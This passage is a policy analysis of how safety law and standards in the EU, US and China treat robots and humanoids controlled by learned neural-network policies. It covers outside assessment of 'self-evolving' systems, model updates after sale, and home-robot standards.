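Annex I of the Regulation lists the products that need a stricter assessment. Ordinary robot arms and humanoids aren't on the list, even if a learned policy controls all their movements, so their makers can do the assessment themselves. Outside assessment becomes compulsory when a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" ensures a safety function. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised for this work, must then examine the design and a specimen, approve the maker's quality system,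 or check each unit. If the learned system is built into a robot, the compulsory assessment covers only that system.

The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A maker might therefore argue that a policy for picking up housings isn't a safety function, even if it usually steers around people. The maker would then need another measure to protect those people, because a policy relied on for protection would meet the definition.

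The text specifies no performance level or failure rate, so a notified body may certify a learned safety function if it finds the evidence convincing. The obstacle is that neither test hours nor safety cases have yet justified a figure near PL d for a general-purpose policy.

Some of the requirements are also hard to reconcile with a neural network. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a network that occasionally fails to detect a hand cannot strictly meet that requirement. However, the Regulation allows makers to come only as close to an objective as the state of the art permits. National authorities may ask for the source code of safety software, but the Regulation defines source code as "unambiguous and understandable to humans", and the weights of a neural network are neither. A more useful rule requires makers of autonomous machines to describe, where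 appropriate, the data, development, testing and validation behind safety-related operations that depend on sensors.

A robot with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", but a general-purpose home robot that accepts any instruction hardly has a defined task. Its maker could define the task broadly, for example as carrying household objects of up to 2 kilograms, and exclude knives and hot oil. The robot would then need a component to recognise a knife or a pan of hot oil and stop the robot from picking it up, and that component may well be learned too.

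The main problem for humanoids is falling. The Regulation requires a machine to be stable enough not to fall over during any action, and an interrupted power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation. A humanoid that collapses beside someone when its battery fails would appear to break both rules, unless its maker can show that the state of the art allows nothing better. The rules on emergency stops are more flexible. A stop must not create additional risks, but it may trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could crouch before its power goes off. ISO 25785-1 should eventually supply the technical detail.

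### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it isn't clear whether a network that protects people needs outside assessment if it is frozen, meaning its weights don't change after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the vast majority of deployed AI systems are frozen.

The wording gives some support to makers who think the rule doesn't cover a frozen network. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the rule shouldn't apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network learns nothing after delivery. The term "self-evolving" also suggests a machine that changes itself, whereas developers run the training that changes a network.

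But the same sentence of the preamble describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed a network's response to a sleeve unlike any in its training data. The preamble also justifies outside assessment of these systems by citing their data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. Data dependence and opacity apply to a frozen network as much as to one that keeps learning. Intertek favours a capability-based reading, in which the timing of the learning isn't decisive, but it sells assessments and so has an interest in that reading.

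The rule's purpose seems a better guide than the word "self-evolving" to which controllers need an independent check. A frozen network that fails to detect people lying on the floor will fail in every robot that uses it from the first day, and its maker may not know about the fault. Continued learning adds the risk that a robot gets worse after its assessment, but it isn't the only reason for an independent check.

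The European Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle the question. So far the Commission has released draft chapters that may still change, according to IBF Solutions. The drafts explain the essential requirements in Annex III, while the disputed category is in Annex I.

The dispute matters most for networks built into a robot. A learned person detector placed on the market separately always needs a notified body if it counts as self-evolving. If a frozen detector doesn't count as self-evolving, it belongs to a separate category for devices that detect people. Makers in that category can avoid using a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal) that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements. Without a standard that covers learned detection, the maker of a frozen detector would probably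 need a notified body either way.

| What protects people | Who assesses it under the Regulation |
|---|---|
| A conventional safety controller built into a robot with a learned policy | The maker |
| A built-in network that keeps learning | A notified body |
| A built-in frozen network | Disputed |
| A separately sold person detector that keeps learning | A notified body |
| A separately sold frozen person detector | A notified body, unless frozen networks don't count as self-evolving and suitable harmonised standards cover the detector |

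### How the 2026 changes to the AI Act affect robots

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied its own requirements to high-risk AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery into a part of the Act where only a few articles apply directly. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, and on quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

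EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that a maker should need one conformity assessment instead of two. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without abolishing them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. For a little over 18 months after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements will apply in full, but it will not have to include the new AI requirements. Until suitable standards exist under the Regulation, makers can also use harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

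The amendment also clarified the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component fulfils a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. As before, the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, even if it isn't meant to protect anyone. A policy that moves a strong arm beside a worker could meet that definition, because a bad command can injure the worker. The amendment's preamble puts more weight on the purpose the provider gives the system, so makers may argue about this too.

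Even then, the AI in a machine is high-risk under this rule only if the machine has to undergo third-party assessment. The rule doesn't cover a robot that its maker may assess alone, even if the robot's policy could seriously hurt someone. If "self-evolving" doesn't include frozen networks, a frozen policy used to keep people safe could therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the AI requirements due in 2028.

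### When the model changes after sale

Under the Machinery Regulation, the effect of an update depends on who makes it, whether the maker planned it and what the certificate covers.

If a notified body has certified the type of a learned safety function, the maker has to report every change that may affect its conformity and get additional approval for it. The certificate lasts at most five years, and a developer who releases a version every three months would produce 20 versions in that time. It is hard to show that retraining a network doesn't affect safety, so most of those versions might need approval. If the certificate covers only a conventional safety controller, the developer can update the learned policy without changing anything certified, as long as the controller's limits don't depend on how the policy behaves. This is a strong practical reason to keep the policy outside the certified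 functions.

If someone changes a robot after sale in a way its maker didn't foresee, the change may be a substantial modification. To qualify, it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also call for either new guards or protective devices that require modifying the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a warehouse company installs another developer's policy on a robot arm. If the arm moves faster under the new policy but the existing monitor still protects people adequately, the company needs no new protection, and the modification isn't substantial. If the new policy also has the arm use a knife, the company may have to add a light curtain and change the safety controller to respond to it. If it does, the modification is substantial, and the company takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer and has to assess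 the modified robot. Installing a policy that makes a humanoid carry heavier loads above its shoulders could also be a substantial modification if the robot needs a wider base to stay upright.

A maker can avoid this by planning for updates, since a foreseen change isn't a substantial modification. According to the preamble, the original risk assessment should cover such updates, but nobody can assess the behaviour of a network that doesn't exist yet. A maker could instead assess conditions that every future version must satisfy, such as speed limits near people and tests with approaching hands. The Regulation also requires the robot to identify its installed safety software at any time, and to keep a record of uploaded versions for five years. Investigators could use that record to find out which version was running when someone was hurt, although the law limits its use to showing authorities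 that the robot conforms.

A non-professional user who substantially modifies a robot for personal use doesn't become its manufacturer. Such a user could install a downloaded policy on a strong home robot and have no duty under the Regulation to assess the result. A safety controller that the new policy can't change, or a physical limit, would still protect the user's family.

### The legal status of ISO 10218

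On 7 September 2026, the Commission listed both parts of the European edition, EN ISO 10218:2025, in the Official Journal under the outgoing Directive. Authorities assume that a robot that meets a listed standard satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. According to IBF Solutions, an unresolved copyright issue had put the listing in doubt.

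The Directive expires on 20 January 2027, so makers of new robots can rely on the listing under it for only about four and a half months. IBF Solutions mentions no listing under the Machinery Regulation. Without one, makers can still follow the standard, but they must themselves show how it meets the new requirements. For a conventional arm this may mean little more than extra paperwork, since many requirements are similar. Robots placed on the market before the changeover can stay there, and type-examination certificates issued under the Directive remain valid until they expire.

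### The United States

The US has no general requirement that an agency approve robots before they go on sale. A3, an industry association, publishes the national standard for industrial robots, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which adopts ISO 10218. Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it, though many industrial customers expect it.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, not robot makers. It has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the employer's duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. If a robot injures a worker, OSHA can point to R15.06 as evidence that the industry knew of the hazard and how to reduce it. It can then penalise the employer, even if a policy update from the maker caused the injury.

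Makers of robots that serve, teach or entertain people in homes and businesses can have a testing laboratory certify the robots to UL 3300, another voluntary standard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous home robot, but only after the robot is on sale.

A builder may therefore sell a strong, cheap robot with a learned policy and no certificate. The risk of lawsuits and the requirements of insurers and customers restrain builders somewhat. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility, wants US policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding rules, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). Voluntary standards can keep up with changing technology more easily, but they don't protect people from makers who ignore them.

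### China

In 2026, China's market regulator approved six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), one sets general rules and another covers platforms for testing robots in simulation. The other four deal with how a robot perceives its surroundings, makes plans and decisions, controls its movements and carries out tasks. Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi Robotics helped draft the perception standard, a recommended standard that covers the functions and performance of perception systems so that buyers can compare products.

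That is useful for choosing a robot, but a perception score doesn't measure safety, since a humanoid may recognise objects accurately and still fall on someone. None of the six titles refers to protective stops, contact forces or safety functions, though the general rules may touch on them.

A draft guideline from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposes creating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. It was open for comment from 25 August to 23 September 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Proposed subjects include capability testing and grading, common interfaces, unique identifiers for robots, ethics and safety governance.

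The ministry also wants enough capacity to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, so many of these robots could be at work before the standards for them exist. China's plan could still produce usable tests sooner than the international process, and Chinese companies make many of the cheapest humanoids.

### Robots in homes

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots, including robots that do chores, help people move or carry people. It dates from 2014. A revision had reached the final approval stage but was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique.

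Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee finds no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for dangers that arise from how people and robots react to each other. Lee acknowledges that the revision covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different situations of use. Related guidance also recognises unpredictability and wrong autonomous decisions as hazards.

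For example, a robot might turn suddenly, causing an older person to step back in surprise. The robot then responds as if the person were making way and starts to pass, and the person falls without the robot touching them. A force limit doesn't prevent this, and a test with a stationary dummy wouldn't reveal it.

The criticism about test methods is the most serious, because an inspector needs a way to tell whether a robot passes. Lee's point about enforcement is a weaker criticism of ISO, because ISO can't enforce its standards. Governments have to do that by making a standard part of the law or by acting against dangerous products. Lee also argues that older people have too little say in the standard, although they are often the intended users and may move differently from the people engineers have in mind.

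Makers could avoid some of these problems by limiting where a home robot works and what it does. Lee objects that a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults isn't really a domestic humanoid. This fairly describes what buyers want, but it doesn't make a robot safe in every home. A maker who can't yet show a robot is safe around toddlers can still sell it for homes where none live, although toddlers sometimes visit those homes.

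In the EU, it may be unclear which law covers a home robot. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment, and its preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. The Regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so a maker might try to claim the exclusion for a humanoid that folds laundry. But the exclusion is a poor fit for a 30-kilogram machine that, unlike a washing machine, walks and can fall on someone.

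### Answers by regime

| Regime | Certificate for a robot with a learned policy | Certificate for the policy as a safety function | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety standards | Yes, if conventional safety functions protect people | No settled route; TS 22440 was still in draft in spring 2026 | Safety functions remain valid if the update changes neither them nor their assumptions; a learned one needs new evidence |
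| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Yes, usually through the maker's own assessment | Legally possible; a notified body must assess self-evolving systems, and the status of frozen networks is disputed | A certified learned function needs approval for changes that may affect conformity; an unforeseen change may require a new assessment |
| United States | Yes, but generally voluntary | No general ban and no settled standard | Depends on the certificate's terms; employers remain responsible for workplace hazards |
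| China's 2026 humanoid standards | They mainly describe capabilities and are not known to create a safety approval | No known route | No known rule |
| ISO 13482 for personal care robots | Yes, under the 2014 edition | No specific test for learned judgement around people | No settled test for whether a new version is as safe |
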